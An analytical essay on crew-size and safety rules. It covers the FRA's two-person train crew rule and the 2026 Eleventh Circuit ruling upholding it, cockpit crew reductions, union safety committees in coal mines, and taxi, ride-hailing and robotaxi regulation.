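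American trains carried about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The usual freight crew is now an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. No federal rule set a minimum crew size until 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes how that rule came about.

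In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and forcing 2,000 from their homes. Its only crew member had parked it for the night on a slope outside the town without setting enough hand brakes, and it ran away with nobody on board. A month later the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety. While the committee was working, another oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from getting worse. The committee's working group missed its April 2014 deadline without agreeing on anything.

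The FRA proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016, but admitted it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019, under President Trump, it withdrew the proposal for lack of data and declared that states could not set a minimum either. SMART-TD, the conductors' union, sued. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw out the withdrawal because it amounted to a national rule allowing one-person crews, which the FRA had never proposed, and because the FRA had not justified overriding the states. The railways' trade association complained in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* that the judges had put their personal opinions ahead of robust data.

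The FRA started again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. That figure probably reflects how well the unions organised more than it reflects the risk. In April 2024 the FRA issued its final rule, which the association called "unfounded and unnecessary" (Lassen, 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)*).

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) makes two crew members the default but allows exceptions:

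- Small and mid-sized railways can keep one-person operations that are at least two years old, even with hazardous cargo. They can also start new ones without hazardous cargo. They must notify the FRA, adopt certain safety procedures and eventually fit an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding.
- The largest railways need the FRA's approval for any one-person crew, and so does a smaller railway that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo this way. The application covers 15 topics and includes a risk assessment. The public has 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days. The test is whether the operation would be at least as safe as with two people.

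Railways that get this approval must send the FRA safety data every year. The 2022 draft would have banned one-person crews from carrying hazardous cargo at all, so the railways got some of what they wanted. But the FRA also tightened the test for approval, which had required only that an operation be "consistent with railroad safety".

### What the accident data showed

The railways sued, and a panel of the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one. The majority and the dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, reviewed the same evidence.

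| Evidence | How the FRA used it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic | It led to the inquiry and the 2016 proposal | Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed |
| Casselton | A larger crew could respond to the fire | The trains had crews of two and three; good planning might let one person do as well |
| Accidents caused by human error, whose rate rose over 40 percent from 2013 to 2022 | A reason for caution | The FRA did not link them to crew size |
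| Freight trains up to nearly three miles long | They are harder to run | The study cited covered 2008 to 2017, before the FRA's withdrawal |
| Positive train control, which brakes a train automatically to prevent some accidents | It suffers outages and does not do eight of a conductor's safety tasks | The research cited dated from 2009 |
| Six research reports on how crews work | A second person notices and corrects errors | The FRA had found the same reports insufficient in 2019 |
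| Comments and testimony | First-hand accounts of near misses and lives saved | They are anecdotes |

The rise in accidents caused by human error is the only national accident trend among these, but it isn't evidence that two people make fewer mistakes than one, which the FRA needed to show. Both sides agreed that the largest railways ran all their mainline trains with at least two people, so most of the trains in the accident figures probably already had two-person crews while the rate was rising. Two people may still make fewer mistakes than one.

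The railways' data were no better. The FRA said in 2019 that one-person crews might have contributed to the industry's improving safety record. But the railways that used them were mostly small, and the safety record of short, slow trains on quiet branch lines is weak evidence about three-mile trains on main lines. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked the FRA to record how many people were in the controlling cab when an accident happened. Some commenters cited this request to argue that the FRA should collect data before it made a rule.

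Lac-Mégantic only partly supports the rule. A second person could have helped set the hand brakes, one of the tasks the FRA says only a second crew member can do effectively. But a ban on leaving oil trains unattended on a slope would have dealt with the cause more directly, whatever the crew size.

The accounts from crews are better evidence, because they describe what the second person does. In one, a small child stayed on the track despite the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and waved to warn the child. In others, conductors opened crossings blocked by stopped trains, once for an ambulance. An engineer alone on a three-mile train would have to walk nearly six miles to check the last car and return, which takes about two hours. As with driverless trucks, much of the benefit of a second person comes after the vehicle has stopped.

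The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked whether the FRA had considered the evidence and explained itself reasonably, and did not decide whether two-person crews are safer. It quoted an older decision that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." Branch replied that the FRA had not identified a single accident caused by having one person instead of two, and had reached the opposite conclusion five years earlier from largely the same evidence. She was right about the evidence, but that doesn't make the rule a mistake. With no data either way, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. The two-person rule failed for lack of data in 2019, and in 2021 the same lack of data helped to defeat the FRA's attempt to protect one-person crews. The 2024 rule puts the burden of proof on the railways, which is reasonable when a bad accident can burn down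 a town centre. It may also settle the question eventually, because the approved one-person operations have to report their results.

### What the train rule costs

The FRA estimated the rule's cost at $6.6 million over ten years, which is small for an industry of this size. The figure leaves out the wages of second crew members because the large railways already employ them and can apply to stop doing so. The railways say the rule's largest cost is the savings they will have to give up.

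In 2016 the FRA put the cost of its earlier proposal at up to $27.7 million, and the railways argued that its later estimate was lower because it left out labour costs. The majority replied that the 2016 estimate included only about $2 million, net of exceptions, for second crew members, less than a tenth of the difference between the two estimates. But neither estimate includes the cost to the large railways if they could run most trains safely with one person and the FRA refused to let them. The railways call the approval test virtually impossible to pass. The majority found no support for this, though the rule was only two years old.

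Commenters also argued that the expense would push freight from trains to trucks. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, the Federal Railroad Administration responds that the costs are lower than they assumed and that it expects no such shift. That's plausible while both trains and trucks have crews. But if trucks lose their drivers and trains have to keep two people, rail will lose some of its cost advantage. Trucks kill more people per ton-mile than trains, so in the total-harm formula the rule would then discourage use of the safer technology, unless driverless trucks turn out to be much safer than ordinary ones.

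### The unions' part in the rule

The Lac-Mégantic disaster drew attention to crew size, and SMART-TD's lawsuit kept the issue open. Without the suit, the 2019 withdrawal of the proposed crew-size rule, which also barred state laws, would have stood at least until the next administration. The unions also kept the government's support after the presidency changed parties. A year before the ruling, SMART-TD (2025) reported that its lawyer had argued for the rule alongside the government's. The engineers' union, the BLET, gave the Trump administration full credit for defending it. The first Trump administration had dropped a similar proposal for lack of evidence, and the evidence had barely changed, so the unions' political influence more likely explains why the second defended the rule.

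After the ruling, the railway associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The National Taxpayers Union, whose foundation had filed a brief for the railways, still argued in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews had been operating safely. The rule was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) in eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations.

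### The third seat in the cockpit

Airline pilots made a similar demand two generations earlier and lost. Early long-distance airliners carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. From 1948 American rules required a flight engineer on airliners over 80,000 pounds, regardless of the cockpit workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, and in 1967 it approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots.

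The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, insisted on a third cockpit crew member. United Airlines flew its 737s with three for more than a decade, while other airlines used two. By 1980 manufacturers were preparing a new generation of two-pilot jets, and ALPA threatened to stop flights across the country. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its findings.

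In July the task force concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, the jet at the centre of the dispute, and that safety did not justify a third. It reached the same conclusion about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development. It also recommended that the FAA improve how it tested crew workload when certifying new cockpits. ALPA kept its word, and Boeing, which had planned a three-seat 767 cockpit for some customers, changed it to two seats.

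Airline accident rates then fell for four decades while the third crew member disappeared. The two-person 757 and 767 had better safety records than older three-person jets such as the 727 and the DC-10. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American airline's passenger flight killed more than one person. Engines, simulators, and systems that warn pilots of nearby ground and aircraft all improved over the same period, so this record doesn't prove that removing the third person helped. But it is hard to reconcile with ALPA's claim that two people were not enough. The union would have been right about safety only if accidents would have fallen even faster with three.

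A third person in the cockpit did sometimes help. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa, and its crew of three, with an instructor who happened to be on board, steered it to a crash landing that 184 of the 296 people survived. But in 1978 a United DC-8 with a crew of three in the cockpit ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was busy with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough, and the captain did not act on it. Airlines responded to such accidents by training captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, which works just as well with two pilots.

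### From two pilots to one

The European manufacturers Airbus and Dassault, a business-jet maker, have since asked whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines could then fly long routes with two pilots instead of three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the risks from a group of research institutes led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

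The study, published in 2025, concluded that with today's cockpits nobody could adequately show that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anybody noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot woken in an emergency would be slow at first. Another problem was how a lone pilot would use the toilet. The study found that flying the whole route with a single pilot was even further from ready.

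The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, had campaigned with ALPA and the international pilots' federation against reduced crews. The unions have an obvious interest, since airlines would need fewer pilots, but the study supported their warnings about the hazards. It is unclear how much the campaign affected the result, because any regulator would list these dangers. EASA also only had to leave the existing requirement in place, whereas the American unions had to get a new one written.

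The unions lost in 1981 and got the answer they wanted in 2025, and there is a good reason for the difference. Suppose each pilot has a probability p of becoming incapacitated on a flight, and that the causes are independent. The chance that all n pilots are incapacitated is then pⁿ. If p is one in a million, an invented figure, the chance is

- one in a million million million with three pilots;
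- one in a million million with two;
- one in a million with one.

Removing the third pilot adds almost nothing to the risk that nobody can fly the aircraft, but removing the second could leave 30 or more of the more than 30 million airline flights each year without a working pilot. Some causes of incapacitation, such as smoke, would affect everyone in the cockpit, including a third pilot. The second pilot would matter less if airliners could reliably land themselves, as some small aircraft already can when a pilot collapses.

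By the same reasoning, a second person is less important on a train than in a cockpit. An alerter can stop a train if the engineer collapses, and a stopped train is usually safe, while an aircraft has to keep flying until someone or something lands it.

### Safety committees in coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) does not oppose coal mining, but researchers have measured its effect on safety more carefully than that of most unions. It helped to win the 1969 law that set up federal safety enforcement in coal mines, then built its own system for using that law. By the 1980s each union mine had a health and safety committee that could carry out its own inspections, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, close a dangerous part of the mine.

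Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as non-union mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that the injury reports were misleading. Non-union miners may hide a bad back for fear of losing their jobs, and unions may encourage their members to report one. This would make union mines look more dangerous than they were, especially on injuries that are easy to hide.

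She therefore compared four measures. Deaths are nearly impossible to hide. Next come traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, which are visible and clearly happened at work. Total injuries are less reliable, and non-traumatic injuries, such as strains that build up over time, are the least reliable of all. Her sample was 2,645 underground bituminous coal mines between 1993 and 2010, observed quarter by quarter for as long as each was producing. The union share of these mines fell from 18.4 percent to 8.9 percent over the period. The model was roughly

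expected injuries = hours worked × exp(a + b·union + c·other factors)

where union is 1 for a union mine and 0 otherwise, so exp(b) is the injury rate in union mines divided by the rate in otherwise similar non-union mines. The other factors included the mine's size, age, productivity, district, past injuries and past penalties.

| Type of injury | 1993–2010 | 1993–1998 | 1999–2004 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
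| Non-traumatic | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| All injuries | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Traumatic | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Deaths | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

A figure below 1 means that union mines had a lower rate. The harder an injury was to hide, the better union mines looked, as Morantz had predicted. Over the whole period, unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 of them, and the estimate for 2005 to 2010 could be due to chance. But the raw figures also show a lower death rate in union mines, which had 21 percent of the deaths, while her averages for mine size imply that they accounted for about 36 percent of the hours worked.

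The main doubt is whether unions caused the difference. Union miners were older, and Morantz had no mine-level data on age, experience or pay. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are. But owners who neglect safety might also be good at keeping unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are, although Morantz knew of no evidence for this.

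As a check, Morantz followed the 164 mines with usable data that had gained or lost a union. In her basic model, their traumatic injury rate was about 10 percent lower when they had a union, but this could be due to chance, and the difference disappeared when she added confidential data on geology and mining methods. Their death rate was about 60 percent lower with a union in the basic model, but the model with the confidential data gave no valid estimate. Morantz gives this test little weight because more than half of these mines had gone through a major disruption, such as a sudden fall in output, around the time their union status changed. Her objection is fair, but it means her main result rests on comparisons between different mines.

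### How unions get rules enforced

One explanation is that union mines get more government attention. Morantz reports that David Weil, an economist who studied mine enforcement in the early 1980s, found that inspectors visited union mines more often and stayed longer. They also issued more citations per inspection, gave owners less time to fix problems and imposed higher penalties. Owners of union mines had less success getting penalties reduced on appeal. Morantz's later work found that some of these differences persisted.

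Weil found much the same in factories in his 1991 study *Enforcing OSHA*, which used federal workplace inspection records from 1985. Unionised manufacturing plants were more likely than comparable non-union plants to get safety and health inspections, faced closer scrutiny during them and paid higher penalties for violations. The law gives workers at both kinds of plant the right to request an inspection and to have a representative accompany the inspector, but unionised workers use these rights more. A union can train somebody to know the rules, and its contract makes it harder to sack a person who complains. This is McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" within a single workplace. But Weil measured enforcement, not injuries, so his study does not show that the plants became safer.

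In mining, inspections probably explain only part of the safety difference between union and non-union mines. Morantz found that the gap in enforcement shrank as mines got bigger, but the gap in serious injuries was greatest in the biggest mines. If inspections were the reason, the injury gap should have shrunk too. In the largest quarter of mines, the traumatic injury rate was 30 percent lower with a union and the death rate 69 percent lower. In the smallest quarter, a union made no clear difference to traumatic injuries.

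The union's own committees are a better explanation, since a large mine has enough members to staff a committee, inspect the site and accompany every inspector. They would also explain why the gap in traumatic injuries opened only in the late 1990s. The UMWA began spending more on training committee members after electing a new president in 1982, and one official told Morantz that building a strong safety culture could take a generation. She considers this the most promising explanation, though the evidence for it is thin.

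### Why crew rules go out of date

A safety committee can deal with current hazards, such as a loose roof, a missing guard or a new machine that nobody has learned to use. It doesn't need to know in advance which technology the mine will adopt, but it needs workers who see hazards, know the rules and can report hazards without losing their jobs. A crew mandate fixes the number of people, and its value depends on what those people still have to do. The 80,000-pound rule made sense when heavy aircraft needed someone to manage the engines, but it mainly protected a job once instruments did most of that work.

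The 2024 train rule partly avoids this problem because a railway can win an exemption by showing that one person is as safe as two. EASA could reconsider its position in the same way if cockpits improve. Such a test works only if the regulator is willing to approve a change when the evidence is good, and neither regulator has had to do so yet. The bills that the Teamsters backed in California had no such test, only a report to lawmakers years later.

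Crew rules and enforcement also depend on each other. Much of the best evidence for the train rule came from crew members who had been on the train when something went wrong, and a railway with smaller crews will have fewer such witnesses. A driverless truck has no crew, so the people best placed to notice its faults are the technicians who maintain it and the remote assistants who respond when it needs help. A law protecting them when they report faults, as a union contract protects a miner, would cost far less than a driver in every cab and would still be useful after the software improved.

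## Equal rules for new rivals: taxis against ride-hailing

Pilots and train crews asked for an extra person on board, while taxi owners and drivers asked only that a new rival obey the rules they already obeyed, a demand that sounds much harder to refuse. Uber and Lyft run ride-hailing apps, through which people carry paying passengers in their own cars. Within 22 months their main services had reached 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada, according to *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024). Uber usually started without permission and dealt with regulators afterwards. Taxi firms opposed it in every city it entered.

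### Safety rules and scarcity rules

Some taxi rules protected passengers. Cities typically checked a driver's criminal and driving record before issuing a licence, inspected the car and made the owner buy commercial insurance. Other rules limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares. In New York, for example, the city sets yellow cab fares and issues a limited number of medallions, the permits that the cabs need.

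A demand for equal rules could refer to safety and insurance requirements or to limits on prices and routes, and economists tend to accept only the first. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) cites a 2014 poll in which all 43 economists on a panel agreed that passengers gain if Uber competes with taxis on an equal footing over "genuine safety and insurance requirements", without limits on prices or routes.

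Taxi owners had far more money at stake in the limits than in rules about driver checks, which could not have made a permit worth $1 million. New York medallions once sold for more than that and now sell for around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). Reckless lending had inflated the price, so Uber doesn't account for the whole fall.

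The taxi industry used a minimum-price rule to keep ride-hailing out of Vancouver for seven years. When Uber prepared to launch in 2012, the provincial transport board classed it as a limousine company, which meant it had to charge at least $75 per trip. Vancouver had 9.4 taxis per 10,000 people, compared with 18 in Toronto and 27 in Montreal. The city charged 522 Canadian dollars for a taxi licence, but access to one sold for 800,000 on the secondary market. Cairncross and colleagues conclude that the board acted to protect the taxi industry, not because of traffic safety or congestion.

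But taxi firms were right that some safety rules had gaps. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco killed six-year-old Sofia Liu while waiting for his next passenger. Ordinary car insurance excludes commercial driving, and Uber said its own policy covered drivers only during a trip. California passed a law closing this gap in 2014.

### Austin's vote on fingerprints

In December 2015 the city council in Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass a fingerprint-based background check. The city's taxi companies were already subject to this rule, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). Uber and Lyft backed a petition that forced a public vote on repealing it, and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. On 7 May 2016 voters kept the rule by 56 percent to 44, with turnout of about 17 percent, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated*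 (2016). Both firms stopped service the following Monday. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes rules of this kind, describes the effect on drivers in *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016).

The rule was the same for both industries, but it was harder on the newcomers. Someone who plans to drive a taxi for years can wait weeks for clearance, while someone who wants to drive on Saturday nights may give up. Lyft said the rules would "make it harder for part-time drivers". An equal rule can therefore still raise rivals' costs, but that doesn't show that taxi firms were behind this one. The mayor and several council members campaigned to keep it, according to Community Impact (2016), and the council had required the same of taxi drivers before they had ride-hailing rivals.

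Fingerprinting didn't make the business impossible either. RideAustin, a local non-profit, started a service within weeks and fingerprinted its drivers. A state law overrode the city's rule in 2017, before anyone could learn whether Austin's passengers had become safer.

### What Massachusetts found

Massachusetts kept the companies' own checks on drivers and added a state search of criminal and driving records. Its 2016 law did not require fingerprints. By April 2017 the state had reviewed nearly 71,000 drivers who had already passed the companies' checks and rejected 8,206, or almost 12 percent, Vaccaro and Adams (2017) reported in the Boston Globe. The companies had themselves turned down 10,080 of 90,105 applications, according to Daniel in the Everett Independent.

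Most of the rejected drivers were not violent criminals. The largest groups were drivers with suspended licences, those who had held a licence for less than three years and those with several serious driving offences, according to CBS News' *Thousands fail background checks for Uber, Lyft*. More than 300 had felony convictions, and 51 were registered sex offenders, about one in 1,400 of all the drivers reviewed.

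Lyft partly blamed the law, which bars the commercial firms that do its checks from looking back more than seven years, according to International Business Times' *Uber, Lyft Drivers Fail Massachusetts Background Check Over DUIs And Other Offences*. If so, ordering more thorough commercial checks would have achieved little, and only a government search could have found the older cases.

The state also rejected people who were probably not dangerous. WHDH, a Boston television station, interviewed a driver whom the state had barred over an incident 41 years earlier. Others lost their work because of charges that never led to a conviction. The state counted its rejections, but that count doesn't measure how many crimes or crashes the check prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare complaints and crashes per trip before and after the check.

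WHDH traces the law to the arrests of Uber drivers for sexual assaults in Cambridge, Norwood and Boston, so the victims who went to the police probably did more to bring it about than the taxi trade did. But the law also put a fee of 20 cents on each ride and set aside five cents of it to help the taxi industry. In Yandle's terms, the taxi firms were the bootleggers, and the Baptists were the people who wanted the background check that the law required.

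### What fingerprints catch and miss

A company's background check usually starts from the name and identity number that an applicant gives. A fingerprint check compares the applicant's prints with state and FBI files. Its clearest advantage is catching applicants who use another person's identity. It can also find old arrests and arrests in other states.

A fingerprint check finds only people whom police have arrested and fingerprinted, so it misses offenders who have never been caught. It would not have identified the Massachusetts drivers with suspended licences or too little experience, because that information is in driving records. It also can't show who is driving a year later.

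The FBI's files also have gaps that can exclude the wrong people. Police send in prints when they arrest someone, but a court's decision to acquit or drop the charge may never reach the file. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that only 20 states had recorded the outcome of more than three-quarters of their arrests. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general whose law firm Uber had hired, warned Chicago in 2016 that because of these gaps, fingerprint checks would shut out black and Hispanic applicants in particular. A law-firm alert on JD Supra adds that processing can take months, and that missing records also let through people who should fail.

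Fingerprinting is therefore a reasonable addition to a search of driving and court records, but a poor substitute for it. It would do less harm if rejected drivers could correct errors in their files before losing work.

### London's refusals

London had two cab trades before Uber arrived. Black cabs can pick up passengers in the street and use a meter, while passengers have to book minicabs in advance. Uber held a minicab operator's licence, which it had to renew with Transport for London (TfL), so the disputes were mostly about whether it was meeting the existing minicab rules.

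Transport for London (TfL) refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017 on grounds of "public safety and security". Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes and how it obtained drivers' criminal-record checks. Uber won a 15-month probationary licence in June 2018 by making concessions. It got two more months in September 2019, with 20 conditions, but TfL again refused to renew the licence that November.

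The second refusal rested on a change to Uber's system that let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, according to Intelligent Transport's *Uber London denied new private hire operator licence by TfL*. They then picked up passengers while posing as the booked driver on at least 14,000 trips, all uninsured. The Conversation puts the number of drivers at 43, an average of about 325 trips each. Some of these drivers had already lost their licences. Another fault let drivers whom Uber had dismissed or suspended open new accounts. In TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, its licensing director accepts that Uber had improved but regards the faults as unacceptable.

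Fingerprinting drivers when they applied would not have prevented this, because the fraud happened after the checks. In 2020 Uber introduced facial checks in Britain, which used software to compare a driver's selfie with the photograph on file. These checks also wrongly excluded people. A black courier for Uber Eats lost his account after repeated failed checks and received a settlement in 2024.

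Cab drivers' groups fought Uber throughout, and in June 2014 they blocked central London in protest. The Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association argued that Uber's app was a taximeter, which minicabs may not use, but the High Court disagreed in 2015. The United Cabbies Group later tried to overturn Uber's 2018 licence by alleging that the magistrate was biased, and it lost too. Neither case concerned whether Uber's drivers were who they claimed to be. The groups probably made it politically easier for TfL to refuse Uber a licence, but the 2019 faults were in Uber's software, which cab drivers could not inspect. In April 2017 a Metropolitan Police officer had complained to TfL that Uber was not reporting serious offences by its drivers.

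An article in The Conversation argues that TfL could make Uber listen only by withdrawing its licence and letting it appeal. This fits the record. Uber could keep running while it appealed, so Londoners never lost the service and the company had a strong reason to fix its faults. In September 2020 a magistrate found that it had improved enough to hold an 18-month licence. In Austin, by contrast, ride-hailing companies could leave and wait for a friendlier state legislature.

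### Did ride-hailing kill people or save them?

Driver checks are meant to deal with a few bad drivers, but ride-hailing could affect far more people by changing how much they drive and in what condition. It might save lives by taking drunk people home, or cause more deaths by putting more cars on the road.

Barrios and colleagues compared road deaths using the dates when ride-hailing first reached each American city. After allowing for local trends, population and income, they found that its arrival was followed by about 3 percent more road deaths, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. Deaths involving drunk drivers did not fall. Traffic and new car registrations rose, and surveys they cite found that fewer than half of rides replaced a car trip. In *Unsafe Uber?*, City Observatory was sceptical of an early draft, and it remained so after the revision.

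Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argue that Uber's arrival dates are a poor measure of its use, because they explain less than 3 percent of the variation in use by neighbourhood. None of the eight estimates they made with such dates was statistically significant. When they used Uber's monthly trip counts for small areas instead, they found that traffic deaths fell where use grew. The fall came mostly at night and at weekends, and they found no effect when they checked daytime deaths alone. They estimate that Uber saved 494 lives in 2019, 214 of them in crashes that police had linked to alcohol.

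| Study | Measure of ride-hailing | Effect on road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Barrios and colleagues | First arrival in each US city | About +3% |
| Anderson and Davis | Uber trips by area and month | −4.0% overall; −6.1% for alcohol-related deaths |
| Cairncross and colleagues, Vancouver | Years without ride-hailing, compared with similar cities | Between −30.6% and +198.6% |
| Cairncross and colleagues, review of 12 papers | Various | −5.4% on average, not statistically significant |

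Anderson and Davis later raised their overall figure to 5.4 percent in areas where ride-hailing operates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). Cairncross and colleagues acknowledge that their Vancouver estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

A rough calculation helps to explain why the answer could go either way. Barrios and colleagues cite a New York report that ride-hailing put 2.8 miles of driving on the road for every mile of personal driving it removed, partly because drivers travel empty between fares. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, cites research that legally drunk drivers pose 13 times the risk of sober ones. Let a sober driver's risk per mile be 1, and let s be the share of the removed miles that a drunk person would have driven. Ride-hailing then reduces deaths if

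13s + (1 − s) > 2.8

which requires s to be above 15 percent. Uber's own analysis, cited by Cairncross and colleagues, puts its cars' rate of fatal crashes per mile at half the national average. That would turn 2.8 into 1.4, and s would only need to exceed about 3 percent. Late on a Saturday night it could easily be higher than either figure, and on a weekday morning it is probably close to zero. This can't fully reconcile the two studies, because Barrios and colleagues found more deaths on weekend nights as well.

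Anderson and Davis probably have the better evidence, since they measured how much people used the service. But Uber's staff decided what data to release, and the data leave out Seattle and New York, where extra traffic was most likely to do harm. If their estimate is right, a rule that drove ride-hailing out of a city would increase road deaths. Austin had about 100 road deaths in 2015, so a 4 percent effect would be about four deaths a year, or fewer if other apps took over some of the trips.

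If Barrios and colleagues are right, the harm comes from extra miles driven, and fingerprints, inspections and insurance would do little to reduce it. The taxi rule that might have helped is the cap on the number of cars, which economists regard as protectionism. New York froze new ride-hailing licences in 2018, mainly because of congestion and drivers' pay.

### Sexual assault

In December 2019 Uber published its first American safety report, covering 2017 and 2018. Over 2.3 billion trips, the company received 5,981 reports of sexual assault in the five most serious categories, including 464 of rape. That is about one report for every 385,000 trips. Riders were the accused in nearly half of the cases, and driver checks can't prevent those. The totals in Uber's next two safety reports were 3,824 for 2019 and 2020 and 2,717 for 2021 and 2022.

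The total across the three reports was 12,522. In August 2025 the New York Times, using sealed court records, found that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 American trips over the same six years. Uber replied that about three-quarters of these were less serious, such as comments about someone's appearance, and that it had not audited them. The two figures differ mostly because they use different definitions, but the published ones gave passengers little idea of how often they might face harassment.

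Neither figure shows whether ride-hailing is more dangerous than taxis, because taxi firms have not published comparable counts. Ride-hailing apps also record the driver, route and time, which could make assaults easier to report and prosecute. A higher count of reports would therefore not necessarily mean more assaults.

Taxi firms did publicise the danger. Their American trade association ran a campaign called "Who's Driving You?", which listed crimes that ride-hailing drivers had allegedly committed. Its remedy was usually taxi-style licensing and fingerprints. The protections inside the app came from elsewhere:

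- In India, Uber added an emergency button in early 2015, after a driver raped a passenger in Delhi and the city banned the service.
- In April 2018, while CNN was investigating assaults by its drivers, Uber announced an emergency button for American riders and yearly repeat checks on drivers. CNN then reported that at least 103 drivers had faced accusations of assault or abuse over four years.
- The same month, 14 women asked Uber's board to release them from a clause that sent their claims to private arbitration. In May the company dropped the clause for individual assault claims and promised to publish a safety report.

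Victims and journalists therefore have the best claim to the credit, along with the authorities in Delhi. The major verdicts came later, although the lawsuits had already forced the disclosure of the records that the Times used. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of a passenger's assault. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix rejected the negligence claim but held Uber responsible for its driver, and awarded $8.5 million to a woman who said he had raped her.

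### When the driver is the rule

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers now both oppose robotaxis. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial pilots in New York State outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February after opposition from unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber backs (Jefferson, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, 2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised her decision (The Star, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). On 31 March New York City let Waymo's test of eight cars lapse (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026).

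New York isn't unusual. By May, labour groups had blocked proposals that would have helped the industry in at least eight states (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, 2026). In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a clause legalising robotaxis after objections from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026). In October, unions warned a committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about the economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

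A coalition including the guild now wants New York's legislature to require a human driver in every vehicle, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). Uber could have fingerprinted its drivers and kept operating, but a robotaxi company can't meet this demand. Some of the old safety rules also lose their purpose, because a robotaxi has no driver to fingerprint, or who could assault a passenger or, as a blind New Yorker told Streetsblog, refuse a guide dog.

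The crash evidence went against the opponents. In July 2026 a Hunter College team under Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner and prominent sceptic, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out errors. In the corrected version, Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (Nessen 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Waymo had never run a driverless service in New York, so the comparison must rely on driving in other cities, which may be easier. Federal investigators are looking into a Waymo car that hit a child near a Californian school, and the company has admitted that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin.

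If the 62 percent reduction is per mile and holds in New York, robotaxis could drive about 2.6 times as many miles as the vehicles they replaced (1/0.38) before they caused as many injury crashes. But the history of ride-hailing suggests that cheap, convenient cars can use up much of that margin by drawing people off trains.

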